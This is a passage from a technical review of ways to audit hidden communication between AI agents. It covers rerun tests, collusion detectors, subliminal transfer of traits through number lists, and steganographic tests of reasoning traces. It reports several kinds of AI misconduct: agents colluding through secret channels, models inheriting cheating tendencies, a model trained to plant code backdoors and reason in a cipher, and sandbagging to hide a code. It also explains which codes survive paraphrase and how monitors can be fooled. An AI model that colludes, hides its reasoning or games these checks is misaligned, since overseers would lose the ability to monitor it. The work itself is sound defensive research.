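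Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to play games in which each player's reward depends on both players' actions. The players could exchange symbols before acting. When the rewards changed every round, the symbols began to predict the sender's own next action, so anyone reading the log would have concluded that the agents were announcing their moves. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action. In the smallest games it averaged 0.187, compared with 0.001 for random messages.

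The researchers then trained new pairs but replaced every symbol with a random one before the other player saw it. No information could get through, yet speaker consistency was 0.198, almost the same as the 0.202 in the matching run with real messages. This happened because one network chose both the action and the message. Its last shared layer had already sorted the situations by the action it would take, so the messages reflected that sorting by accident. When separate networks chose the action and the message, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

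Lowe and colleagues suspect that when an agent's messages and actions come from the same network, the messages can predict the agent's actions without influencing the receiver. Language-model agents are built this way, so an auditor who finds that an agent's odd phrases predict its own next step may not have found communication.

### Changing the message and rerunning the receiver

To test whether a message changes what the receiver does, the auditor saves the receiver's state, including its instructions, memory and files, just before the message arrives. The auditor then reruns the receiver from that state many times with the original message and many times with an altered one. The reruns with the original are necessary because a language model picks its words partly at random and may act differently each time.

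| Alteration | What it preserves | What a change in behavior suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the message | Nothing | The receiver used the message, or the gap confused it |
| Replace it with a message from another run | Style and typical length | Something specific to this message mattered |
| Shuffle its words or symbols | Vocabulary and length | The order mattered |
| Paraphrase it | Plain meaning | The exact wording mattered |

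Deleting messages is the easiest way to alter them, but the results are the hardest to interpret. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks often fail on unfamiliar input, so a receiver may do worse without its usual messages even if they contained nothing useful. Substituting a message from another run avoids this problem because the receiver still gets a familiar kind of input.

Replacing messages isn't enough when they are in readable English, because their plain meaning should also affect the receiver. "Check the left pump" should send it to the left pump. The auditor has to keep the plain meaning and change the wording. If the receiver goes left after "please check the left pump" but calls for a shutdown after "kindly check the left pump", the choice between "please" and "kindly" is carrying a payload. If rewording doesn't change what the receiver does, the result is less informative.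 Ghanem cites earlier work in which hidden collusion survived paraphrasing, and a payload could, for example, lie in which facts the sender chose to mention.

Lowe and colleagues turned this kind of test into a measure called the causal influence of communication. In a single situation o, it is

Σ p(m) p(a|o,m) log₂ (p(a|o,m) / p(a|o)),

added up over every message m and action a. This is the mutual information between message and action when the tester, not the sender, decides which message arrives. The tester then averages it over many situations. In the experiment above, changing the message made almost no difference to the other player's action in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

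The auditor can similarly test signaling by changing what the sender knows. In the earlier incident-report example, the auditor could not detect the leak from the log, but can rerun the sender on the same report with only the private fact reversed. A leaking sender will then reverse the spare feature of its message, while an honest one will still set it at random.

A receiver may also store a message and act on it much later, so checking only its next action can miss the effect. Lowe and colleagues suggest trying a small sample of messages and following the receiver for longer. This takes more work, and the auditor needs a copy of the agents' whole environment where the reruns can do no harm.

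### A permutation test on 40 runs

Sometimes the auditor has only the logs of past runs. Suppose that in each of 40 runs, one agent opens with either phrase A or phrase B, and the other then chooses left or right.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase A | 16 | 4 |
| Phrase B | 4 | 16 |

Left and right are equally common overall, so the choice has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the phrase is known, the odds are 80 to 20, which leaves 0.72 bits. The mutual information is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits. Estimates like this are too high on average, for the reason given in the section on entropy, but for a table of this size the expected excess is only 1/(2 × 40 × ln 2), or about 0.02 bits.

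A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce 0.28 bits. The auditor leaves the 40 choices in place, shuffles the phrases among the runs and recalculates the mutual information. Most shuffled tables are close to an even split. About one in 2,800 reaches 0.28 bits, which gives a p-value of 0.00036. The weakest split that would pass at the 5% level is 14 to 6 and 6 to 14.

The phrase and the choice are almost certainly correlated, but one need not cause the other. For example, half of the runs might have been urgent tasks and half routine, and both agents might have been able to see which.

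| Task | Phrase | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | A | 16 | 2 |
| Urgent | B | 2 | 0 |
| Routine | A | 0 | 2 |
| Routine | B | 2 | 16 |

These rows add up exactly to the first table. In urgent tasks the first agent usually says A and the second usually goes left, and in routine tasks they do the opposite, which they can do without paying attention to each other.

The auditor can control for this by shuffling phrases only among runs with the same kind of task. Here every such shuffle gives at least 0.28 bits, so the p-value is 1 and the evidence for a link between phrase and choice disappears. This method controls only for causes that the auditor has thought of and recorded. The agents might also have read the same web page or noticed the same time of day.

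The auditor can solve that problem with reruns in which a coin toss decides which phrase the receiver gets, so the phrase can't depend on the task, the web page or anything else. A receiver that responds only to the task will split about evenly after each phrase. If the 16-to-4 pattern persists, the phrase itself is influencing the receiver.

A pooled table can also hide real communication. Suppose the receiver goes left after phrase A when a valve is open and right when it is closed, and does the reverse after phrase B. If the valve is open half the time, both rows of the table will show 10 left and 10 right. The mutual information will be zero, even though the receiver relies on the phrase every time. Lowe and colleagues describe the same failure in a measure that other researchers had used to detect listening. Comparing phrases within one situation at a time avoids this problem.

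Weak effects take many reruns to detect. If swapping one phrase for another raises the chance that the receiver goes left from 45% to 55%, the auditor needs about 390 reruns with each phrase to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

A message can change what the receiver does without helping it. To measure the benefit, *Generalizing Emergent Communication* compares a receiver that gets messages with one that gets none and one that sees everything the sender sees. If they finish a task in 15, 30 and 10 steps respectively, the messages provide (30 − 15)/(30 − 10), or 75%, of the possible benefit. The steganographic gap is a related measure.

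### Detecting collusion in groups of agents

In a large group, the auditor may not know which messages to alter, and some of the agents may belong to companies that won't allow reruns. Three recent detectors use only what the agents say and do.

Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025) is the closest to the permutation test above. According to Ghanem, it looks for mutual information across repeated runs. Ghanem criticises it for adapting only to codes from a fixed family and for testing agents without tools, which would give them many more ways to signal.

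Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, start from the outcome instead. They give agents a shared task with a known scoring rule, such as assigning software jobs or transferring patients between hospitals. An agent's regret is the best reward it could have had by changing only its own action, minus the reward it got. The measure of collusion is the coalition advantage:

average regret of the other agents − average regret of the suspects.

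Suppose two suspected agents fall short of their best possible rewards by 1 and 2 points, and three other agents fall short by 3, 4 and 5. The average shortfalls are 1.5 and 4, so the coalition advantage is 2.5. The suspects might have had easier jobs, so the auditor also needs to measure the advantage in control runs where they have no private channel. If it is 2 in those runs, only 0.5 remains unexplained.

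Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a secret channel without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs that had only a public channel. They also had a language model read the conversations and rate them for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Result compared with no secret channel | Agents given no hint | Agents told to favor themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
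| Collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

They conclude that most models tend to collude when given the opportunity, but a rise in 11 of 19 models is weak support for that. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 32% of the time. The evidence is much stronger for agents that had been told to favor themselves, because 15 or more would rise by chance only about 1% of the time.

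The two measures often gave different results. Some agents planned in text to collude and then acted normally, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their conversation looked harmless. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually gained an advantage while the group's overall score stayed close to normal, so an operator watching only that score would have missed the advantage.

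Colosseum needs a task with a known scoring rule and a list of suspects. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of an extra channel. Giving the control pair a second public channel of the same size would help.

Ghanem's proposed detector combines five signals and needs neither a scoring rule nor the agents' cooperation. Each signal can also have an innocent cause.

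| Signal | What the detector looks for | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information across runs | Messages that predict an outcome, such as who wins an auction | A bid that mentions a low price is more likely to win |
| Identity shuffle | Results that depend on which agent is which | The agents have different jobs |
| Shift in the text | Word frequencies that differ from innocent traffic | A new subject or prompt |
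| Timing | Unusual or regular gaps between messages | A scheduled task or a busy server |
| Tool calls | Unusual sequences of calls or unusual inputs to them | A new tool |

The identity shuffle is a permutation test on the agents' names. Suppose supplier A withdraws from 30 of the auctions that supplier B wins. The auditor shuffles the suppliers' names many times, recounts each time, and gets an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 3. The real count of 30 is (30 − 20)/3, or about 3.3, standard deviations above that average. A and B may be colluding, or they may specialise in different goods.

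A classifier combines the five signals into one score, because a sender that hides a payload well in the text may still be detectable from its timing or tool calls. Conformal calibration on control runs sets the threshold. Nobody knows yet how well this classifier works. Ghanem expects the hardest case to be agents that signal by choosing which true statements to make. Colosseum could still detect those agents if their choices visibly distort the outcome, but not if the effect is small. Other detectors use the agents' internal activations.

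### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported that the inherited traits can include a fondness for owls and violent tendencies.

The effect is called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed most of the original procedure:

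1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a particular animal and thought about it all the time.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
4. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on those replies. The student never saw the instruction about the animal.
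5. They put 50 questions to the student, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its responses before training and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, a team that includes members of the original one, found that more complicated traits also transfer.

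| What the student acquired | What it trained on | Comparison | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to cheat at chess | 100,000 number lists | 10.9% before training | 58.3% |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a female name | About 90,000 number lists | 0.0% with male names | 23.5% |
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to unrelated requests | 27.3% before training | 59.8% |

In the first two experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, not just the numbers it chose. The French habit also transferred through the numbers alone, but this took 4.5 million lists and peaked at only 17.0%. For the chess result, the researchers trained other students on numbers from ordinary teachers and from randomly altered ones. These students tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers was not enough to cause the cheating.

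### Looking for the trait in the data

Reading the data doesn't reveal the trait, because the filtered lists contain only numbers. The students that learned to answer in French had seen no French or names.

Filtering words out of ordinary text can fail too. In one experiment in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), the teacher favored a commercial name, and Madl removed that name from everything the student learned to predict. The student's probability of producing the name still rose about 2,500-fold, to an average of 0.40. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of tokens that the model represents similarly to the name, and those increases were enough to transmit the preference.

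Calculating the likelihood ratio from the first section requires access to both the teacher and the original model. Dubiński and colleagues calculated how much more likely each number list was under the French-speaking teacher than under the original model, and trained their students on the half with the largest differences. An auditor who has only the numbers might look for a change in their frequencies. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed eleven small models as they developed, and found that the entropy of the teacher's first number fell as the transfer of a preference for dogs became stronger. But a fall in entropy has many possible causes and would not identify the trait.

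The signal also depends on more than frequencies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues destroyed the effect by shuffling the numbers within replies, and that another team did the same for text by paraphrasing it. Both are easy precautions for anyone about to train on another model's output, though the paper also cites later work in which paraphrasing was not a reliable defense.

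The more direct test is to train two copies of the student, one on the suspect data and one on matched data from a clean teacher, and compare their behavior. Like the interventions above, this changes the message, but here the receiver responds by changing its weights. The auditor has to guess which behavior to look for. For example, a test without a female name in the prompt would have missed the French habit.

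Even a well-chosen question can miss a change in the receiver if the test setting is wrong. Nief and colleagues trained some student models with an opening instruction that called them ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, these models mentioned wolves in 97.9% of responses, compared with 0.9% when the instruction called them Qwen.

Madl tried to predict transfer before any training took place by comparing the direction of the student's first weight update with the direction in which the teacher's weights moved when it acquired its trait. This predicted transfer with an AUROC of 0.997 in a small image-recognition network, but it did not provide a usable screen for language models. A tendency to agree with users' false statements transferred at about 63% of the teacher's strength, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it.

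### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls passed between copies of one model but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with letter counting. A student built on Nemotron, a different model from the teacher's, scored 9.8% before training on the teacher's answers and 9.5% after. Direct training raised its score to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill.

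Researchers traced the signal to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different numbers. An early explanation was that some number tokens are entangled with animal tokens, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. But transfer continued when the researchers trained only on numbers that were not entangled.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how training on those numbers gives the student the trait. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to shift its behavior. Telling a model that it loves owls has much the same effect as adding such a vector. The vector makes the model talk about owls and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that learns to pick the same numbers ends up with a similar vector,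 which makes it love owls too. In another model, the vector for owls affects the choice of numbers differently, so copying the numbers doesn't produce the trait.

When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred. Cancelling the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. The theory also predicted which of 16 animals would transfer: the ones that didn't had vectors with little effect on the model. But the theory may not cover everything, because the best single vector Dubiński and colleagues found for letter counting reached 48.8%, compared with the student's 59.8%.

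*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains why the student usually needs tens of thousands of examples. When the student saw the teacher's full probabilities, it recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred number lists. When it saw only the numbers the teacher picked, it did much worse, even with tens of thousands of lists, because each number is a random draw and reveals very little about the probabilities behind it. For the same reason, an auditor can't expect to find the trait in a handful of lists.

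Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. But LoRA is very common, so this limits the risk without removing it. The transfer of Madl's commercial names also did not depend on a shared starting point. Using a different base model is therefore a useful precaution against the number-list effect, but not against every kind of hidden transfer.

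### Whether this counts as communication

Subliminal learning meets both of Lowe and colleagues' conditions. The numbers depend on the teacher's trait, so they carry information in the information-theoretic sense, and they change what the student does.

Unlike in the prisoners' problem, a teacher model can influence a student model without any intent or agreement to communicate. The code is a by-product of the two models' common origin. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, removed the teacher. They generated uniformly random numbers, calculated which ones would push a model toward naming a certain animal, and left some of the others out of its training. This changed the model's favorite animal. If there was a sender, it was the people who chose which numbers to leave out, and an auditor who tested the original list would have found only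 random numbers.

Subliminal learning is therefore more accurately called a hidden channel than a conversation. Nief and colleagues warn that an attacker might deliberately use it to plant traits in training data. But the effect works through training, so two agents with fixed weights can't use it to pass messages during a task. An auditor should first find out whether any agent in the system trains on another's output.

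## Checking a model's reasoning trace for coded content

In a reasoning trace, the sender and the receiver are the same model. Researchers call the reasoning encoded when the trace contains useful information that the model can read and a person can't. An auditor can test for this by changing the trace or giving it to a different reader.

### Strange wording in o3 and R1

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote the best-known examples of strange reasoning text. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Schoen and colleagues published an odd passage from o3 in a 2025 study of training against scheming. Anwar and colleagues reprint it and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

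Also in 2025, Jose reported illegible traces from several reasoning models. The language model GPT-4o scored each trace, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. Traces from DeepSeek's R1 model averaged 4.3, and some were complete gibberish.

Much of that gibberish probably came from a technical fault. Jose had run R1 on Targon, one of several companies that host the model. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the experiment on another host, Novita, using the same 100 science questions, three traces per question and the same judge.

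| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The gibberish did not seem to help R1. On questions where the Targon traces had averaged 7 or more, 78% of the Targon answers were wrong, compared with 48% on Novita. Jose found the rerun convincing and added that the judge had inflated some scores for reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. Jose also pointed out that illegible reasoning might help a model somewhat, even if readable reasoning would help more. An auditor who finds gibberish in a hosted model's traces should try another host before looking for a code.

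### By-product, shorthand or code

Odd wording that persists on a reliable host could still be a by-product of training. A model's style can drift if training doesn't reward readable English, as happened with Facebook's negotiating bots. The wording could also be a useful shorthand, like a person's private notes, or a code that other capable readers can't understand.

The LessWrong contributor thinks o3's wording is drift, because an efficient shorthand would have no reason to repeat a word. But repetition could still be useful, because every extra token, whatever it is, gives the model more computation before it has to answer. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it believes that its recent Claude models get a limited benefit from meaningless filler such as "1 2 3". The benefit is limited because a model can work on several things in parallel during the filler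 but can hardly build one step on another.

These explanations predict different results if the auditor removes the odd words or shows them to another model.

| Explanation | Removing the odd words | Showing them to another model |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of training | Changes little | Doesn't help it |
| Extra computation | Hurts, but filler makes up for it | Helps no more than filler |
| Shorthand | Hurts | Helps, perhaps after some study |
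| Code | Hurts | Helps little or not at all |

The results will rarely be this clear. Removing words, like deleting messages, may hurt performance just because the edited trace is unfamiliar to the model. Shorthand and code also differ only in how hard they are for another reader to understand, so the answer depends on which other model the auditor chooses to read the trace.

### Reasoning text in 2026 models

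Anthropic's system cards, which describe the tests it runs before releasing a model, show how its models' reasoning traces changed during 2026. In April, Anthropic described the traces of Claude Mythos Preview as consistently understandable and written in the same ordinary language as its answers. By June, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 called that model's traces somewhat denser and harder to interpret than those of earlier models, with more jargon. Denser text makes a code harder to notice, though it is not necessarily encoded.

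A model that uses a code on purpose also has to control what it writes while reasoning. OpenAI gives its view in the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a test of this ability in which the model had to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. Mythos 5.1 did better than every earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor.

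Training pressure can make traces less revealing, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that this can happen even when developers score only the model's final output.

### Asking a language model to judge legibility

The quickest test, which Jose used, is to have a language model rate how readable each trace is. It needs only the text and takes little enough compute to run on every trace, but it produces both false positives and false negatives.

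Checking whether a trace is readable raises false alarms because text can be hard to read for many innocent reasons, including a faulty host, dense technical work and drift during training. It also misses codes because encoded reasoning can be readable. For example, a model might record one result with a numbered list and another with a bulleted list, then use that choice later in the trace, and a judge would see two tidy lists. Comparing the text's statistics with those of innocent traces would help only if the auditor had traces known to be innocent.

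Some researchers measure how useful a trace is to another model instead of asking for an opinion. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue for assessing traces by how they interact with weaker models, since monitoring often depends on them. Anwar and colleagues describe a 2025 method by West and colleagues that gives a weaker model an unfinished trace. The trace counts as intelligible if the weaker model can continue it without a sharp drop in performance. West and colleagues also trained a strong model while a weaker one occasionally wrote the next token. This made the strong model less accurate, although it still outperformed the weaker one.

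These tests are less likely than a judge to penalise text just for looking odd. They could still miss a payload that isn't needed to solve the task. If a trace solves a math problem in plain English and also stores a password in its choice of synonyms, the weaker model can finish the problem without decoding the password.

### Paraphrasing the traces and retraining

If a model hides part of its reasoning in wording or layout, paraphrasing the trace should destroy that part. An auditor could paraphrase each paragraph as the model writes it and check whether its answers get worse. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) reports an exploratory experiment in which just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on math problems by 7%. A drop in accuracy after live paraphrasing might therefore come from the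 interruptions alone.

Roger used retraining to avoid the interruptions:

1. Collect 10,000 traces in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved math problems correctly.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them in a standard style.
3. Train one copy of the base model, the version from before reasoning training, on the original traces and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare how often the two copies solve new problems at the first attempt.

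The copy trained on paraphrases did almost as well as the other. This suggests that a code in the wording contributed little to the original model's success.

Roger also estimated how much a code could have contributed. The two copies differed by about 1.4 percentage points. After reading the paraphrases, Roger judged that they had destroyed at least a fifth of any link between wording and later reasoning. If a fifth of the code adds at most 1.4 points, the whole code adds at most 1.4/0.2, or 7 points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. A difference of 5 points would have been much more worrying, because by the same calculation a code could add up to 25 points. Roger called this a rough sketch, partly because a small amount of readable reasoning might account for most of the 50 points.

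Two other copies, one trained on empty traces and the other on traces that only counted from 1 to 3,000, performed poorly, which showed that the content of the traces mattered. Roger also deleted words at random before training a smaller model. Deleting 20% of them hurt performance badly, but equally for originals and paraphrases. The model may have had trouble learning from damaged text, so the result is little evidence about whether the traces contained a code.

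Similar scores from the two copies are not proof that there was no code:

- The paraphraser may have kept the code or replaced it with an equivalent one. If it turned every numbered list into a bulleted list and every bulleted list into a numbered one, the choice of list would still carry the same information.
- The code may have helped the original model discover good ways to reason, which the paraphrases then taught to the new copy in plain English.
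- The copy trained on the originals may not have learned to use the code. An auditor can check for this by comparing it with the model that wrote the traces, since a copy that had missed an important code should do much worse.

A large difference would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have removed useful steps or written in a style that was harder for the base model to learn. Roger tried to limit these problems by asking for common formatting and discarding pairs in which the paraphrase was 25% longer or shorter than the original.

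Anthropic has since used this test on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. For Mythos Preview, it used 9,000 math traces and a different paraphraser, Claude Sonnet 4, and the two copies again performed very similarly. The system card concludes that people can likely understand most of the information the model uses in its math traces. The risk report makes the stronger claim that the test shows the model does not use its math traces in ways people can't read. The system card's wording fits the evidence better, because the test can't detect a code that survives paraphrasing.

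The traces came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, saved after most of its reinforcement learning. They involved no tools, so the test provides little evidence about traces from long coding tasks. The tables of contents of the June and September system cards list tests of how well the models control their reasoning text, but not this test.

### Which codes survive a paraphrase

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasing on six codes they had planted. They trained a model to summarise loan applications in a way that signalled the applicant's nationality, and to decide each loan from such a summary. In this artificial task, nationality alone determined the correct decision, while the financial details predicted it only about 70% of the time.

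The trained model decided every case correctly from its own summaries. The researchers then had a second copy of the base model paraphrase the summaries, first with mild instructions adapted from Roger's and then with aggressive instructions to disrupt every possible code. The table shows how often the trained model still decided correctly, where 50% is the accuracy of guessing.

| What carried the signal | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
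|---|---|---|
| Upper-case or lower-case headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or one with invented risks | 100% | 95% |
| Good or bad interpretation of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphrase removed only the code based on active and passive voice. Neither version removed the last two codes, because they are part of the meaning, which a good paraphrase preserves.

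The 38% for "employment" and "job" is worse than guessing. The aggressive paraphraser may often have replaced one word with the other, which would reverse the signal instead of removing it. If so, a new model trained on those paraphrases could learn the reversed code.

The aggressive paraphraser also changed facts in 16% of summaries, compared with 3% for the mild one. In one case, it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly expenses. Aggressively paraphrasing ordinary summaries that contained no code lowered another model's accuracy from 67% to 59% on loans it should reject. An auditor who saw only that drop might wrongly conclude that the paraphrasing had removed a code.

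These results show that paraphrasing can fail to remove a code, but they don't establish that it failed in Anthropic's tests. The codes here were deliberately consistent, and one that emerged during training might be messier and easier to destroy. Math also offers fewer ways to hide information in meaning than a loan summary does, though a model could still encode information in the order in which it tries different methods.

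### How the steganographic gap works

Anwar and colleagues test for coded content by comparing how much the same trace helps two models. The receiver is the model under suspicion, and the sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If the trace helps the receiver much more than the sentinel, it probably contains something only the receiver can read.

The test rests on the idea of usable information, which is the improvement in a reader's best possible score when it sees the trace:

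I = max E[u(Y, d(X, Z))] − max E[u(Y, d(X))].

Here X is the task, Z is the trace and Y is the correct answer. d is any answering method available to the reader, u is the score for an answer, and E is the average over many tasks. If u is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, I is the gain in accuracy.

Unlike the mutual information used earlier, usable information depends on the reader. An encrypted answer key has the same mutual information with the answers no matter who holds it, but it only raises the score of someone who can decrypt it.

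The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers' gains:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

Dividing by the receiver's gain gives the normalised gap:

normalised gap = gap / I(receiver) = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver).

When both gains are positive and the receiver's is larger, this is the share of the trace's usable information that the sentinel misses. A value of 0 means both readers gain equally, and 1 means only the receiver gains.

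For example, one of the models that Anwar and colleagues trained to track coin flips had four code words, "Sun" and "East" for heads and "Moon" and "West" for tails. When the model read its own traces as the receiver, its accuracy rose by 0.52 (52 percentage points). A sentinel that could decode only "Sun" and "Moon" gained 0.37. The gap is 0.52 − 0.37 = 0.15, and the normalised gap is 0.15/0.52, or 0.29, which means the sentinel missed 29% of the receiver's gain.

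When the sentinel knew none of the four words, the normalised gap was 0.92, so the sentinel's gain was only about 0.04. The gap was close to zero when the receiver read the traces alongside an identical sentinel.

To measure the gains, the auditor has each model answer the same tasks with and without the trace. Both models must answer immediately, so that the trace is the only reasoning available to them. The gap between their gains combines four measured accuracies. If each accuracy comes from n independent answers, the standard error of the gap is at most 1/√n. With 100 answers each, that limit is 0.10, and a gap of 0.15 could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers each, it is about 0.03, and the same gap would be strong evidence of a real difference.

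The test can detect even perfectly hidden payloads, which leave no statistical evidence in the text. The size of the gap depends more on how useful the payload is for the task than on how long it is. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines the correct decision, but the test may miss thousands of bits that don't affect the task.

### Testing the gap on planted codes

Anwar and colleagues first checked whether the gap grows as a trace becomes harder to read. A Qwen model wrote traces for coin flips, school math problems and difficult multiple-choice questions. The receiver always saw the original traces, while the sentinel saw copies with varying proportions of the words scrambled by Rot13. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were scrambled to 1 when all of them were. This shows that the measure works as intended, but not that the model could reason in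 Rot13, since the receiver never had to read any.

A smaller sentinel gave a negative gap when few words were scrambled. It was worse than the receiver at the tasks without help, so it gained more from the traces. An auditor using this kind of sentinel could miss a weak code, because the sentinel's extra gain would cancel out the receiver's advantage.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher that replaces pairs of letters. The model had to solve a programming problem and add a backdoor that a secret input would activate. The auditing task was to recover the secret from the trace. As training examples increased from 2,000 to 6,000, the receiver's advantage over every sentinel they tried grew.

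Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. The researchers suggest that models from the same family may read each other's ciphers more easily, or that stricter safeguards in the newer model may have interfered. So the most capable model available is not always the best sentinel.

Whether the gap reveals scrambling also depends on the auditing task. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so scrambled math traces still helped the sentinel find the right answer, and the gap stayed near zero. But when the task was to detect whether a trace mentioned being tested, the gap rose sharply with the share of scrambled words.

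Giving the sentinel more time to reason reduced the gap. When the researchers added the word "Wait" to extend its reasoning about coin-flip traces, it more often inferred that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails, and its accuracy improved. They also trained a paraphraser to shrink the gap without changing the receiver's answers. The paraphraser almost eliminated the gap, more by making the coded content useful to the sentinel than by removing it.

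### When everyone can read the signal

The test is meant to exclude signals that any capable model can understand. Anwar and colleagues checked this with another version of the loan task, in which the correct decision was to reject English applicants and accept Welsh ones. They trained a model to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh applicants positively, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. When it then decided each loan from its own summary, it was right about 90% of the time, so the tone carried information.

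The sentinel was the same model without this training, and both models decided about 88% of the loans correctly from the summaries. The sentinel gained about 0.22, twice the receiver's gain of about 0.11, which gives a normalised gap of −1. Neither model could infer the applicant's nationality from the summary. By the researchers' definition, there was no steganography, because the sentinel could read the signal relevant to the loan decisions.

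This is a reasonable definition of a hidden code, but it doesn't show that the summaries were fair or honest. A person reading one negative summary would see a weak application and have no reason to suspect that nationality had influenced the summary. To find the bias, the auditor would have to change only the nationality on an application and compare the summaries. In the experiment that inspired this one, the model moved from tone to a private code after much more training, and the gap became positive.

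One of the six planted codes used a similar signal, whether the same facts were interpreted as good or bad, but it produced a gap of 28 percentage points. The choice of sentinel may explain the difference. The sentinel for the six codes had trained on ordinary summaries and may have learned to focus on financial details instead of tone. It was right 72% of the time, close to the maximum those details allow.

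All six codes produced a positive gap, between 27 and 52 points, including the two that survived both paraphrases. The code based on upper-case and lower-case headings had the largest gap, but part of it arose because the sentinel was less accurate on an unfamiliar writing style. When the researchers had the sentinel rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, which reduces the gap from 52 points to about 35.

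### When the gap gives the wrong answer

A positive gap shows that the receiver got more from the trace than the sentinel did. The trace may contain a code, or the sentinel may be less capable, less familiar with the subject or poorly prompted. The auditor can try several sentinels of different ability and give each time to study the trace. If the gap persists with sentinels at least as capable as the receiver, a code is more likely. Even then, the gap doesn't show whether the model meant to hide anything.

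A trace can also contain hidden content when the gap is near zero. The auditor may have chosen a task that the hidden content doesn't affect, as with the Rot13 math traces. Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks based on specific threats, such as finding a backdoor or recovering a secret. The test may also end before the hidden content has any effect, for example if the trace contains an instruction for an agent to wait until a certain date.

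A receiver that recognises the test could hide its advantage by doing badly on purpose. Ignoring the trace completely would look suspicious, so the receiver would have to aim for roughly the sentinel's score. Keeping the sentinel's identity secret, or using several sentinels, would make that score harder to match.

The auditor must also be able to replay the trace to both models and observe their decisions safely. This is usually possible with reasoning traces, because another model can read the text and a sandbox can contain any actions. It is harder if the model's developer shows users only a summary, which is effectively a paraphrase and may no longer contain the coded content.

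The normalised gap is unreliable when the trace barely helps the receiver. If the receiver gains 0.02 and the sentinel gains 0.01, the normalised gap is 0.5, even though the gains differ by only one percentage point, which is probably noise. The auditor should report both gains alongside the normalised gap.

### How well models reason in ciphers

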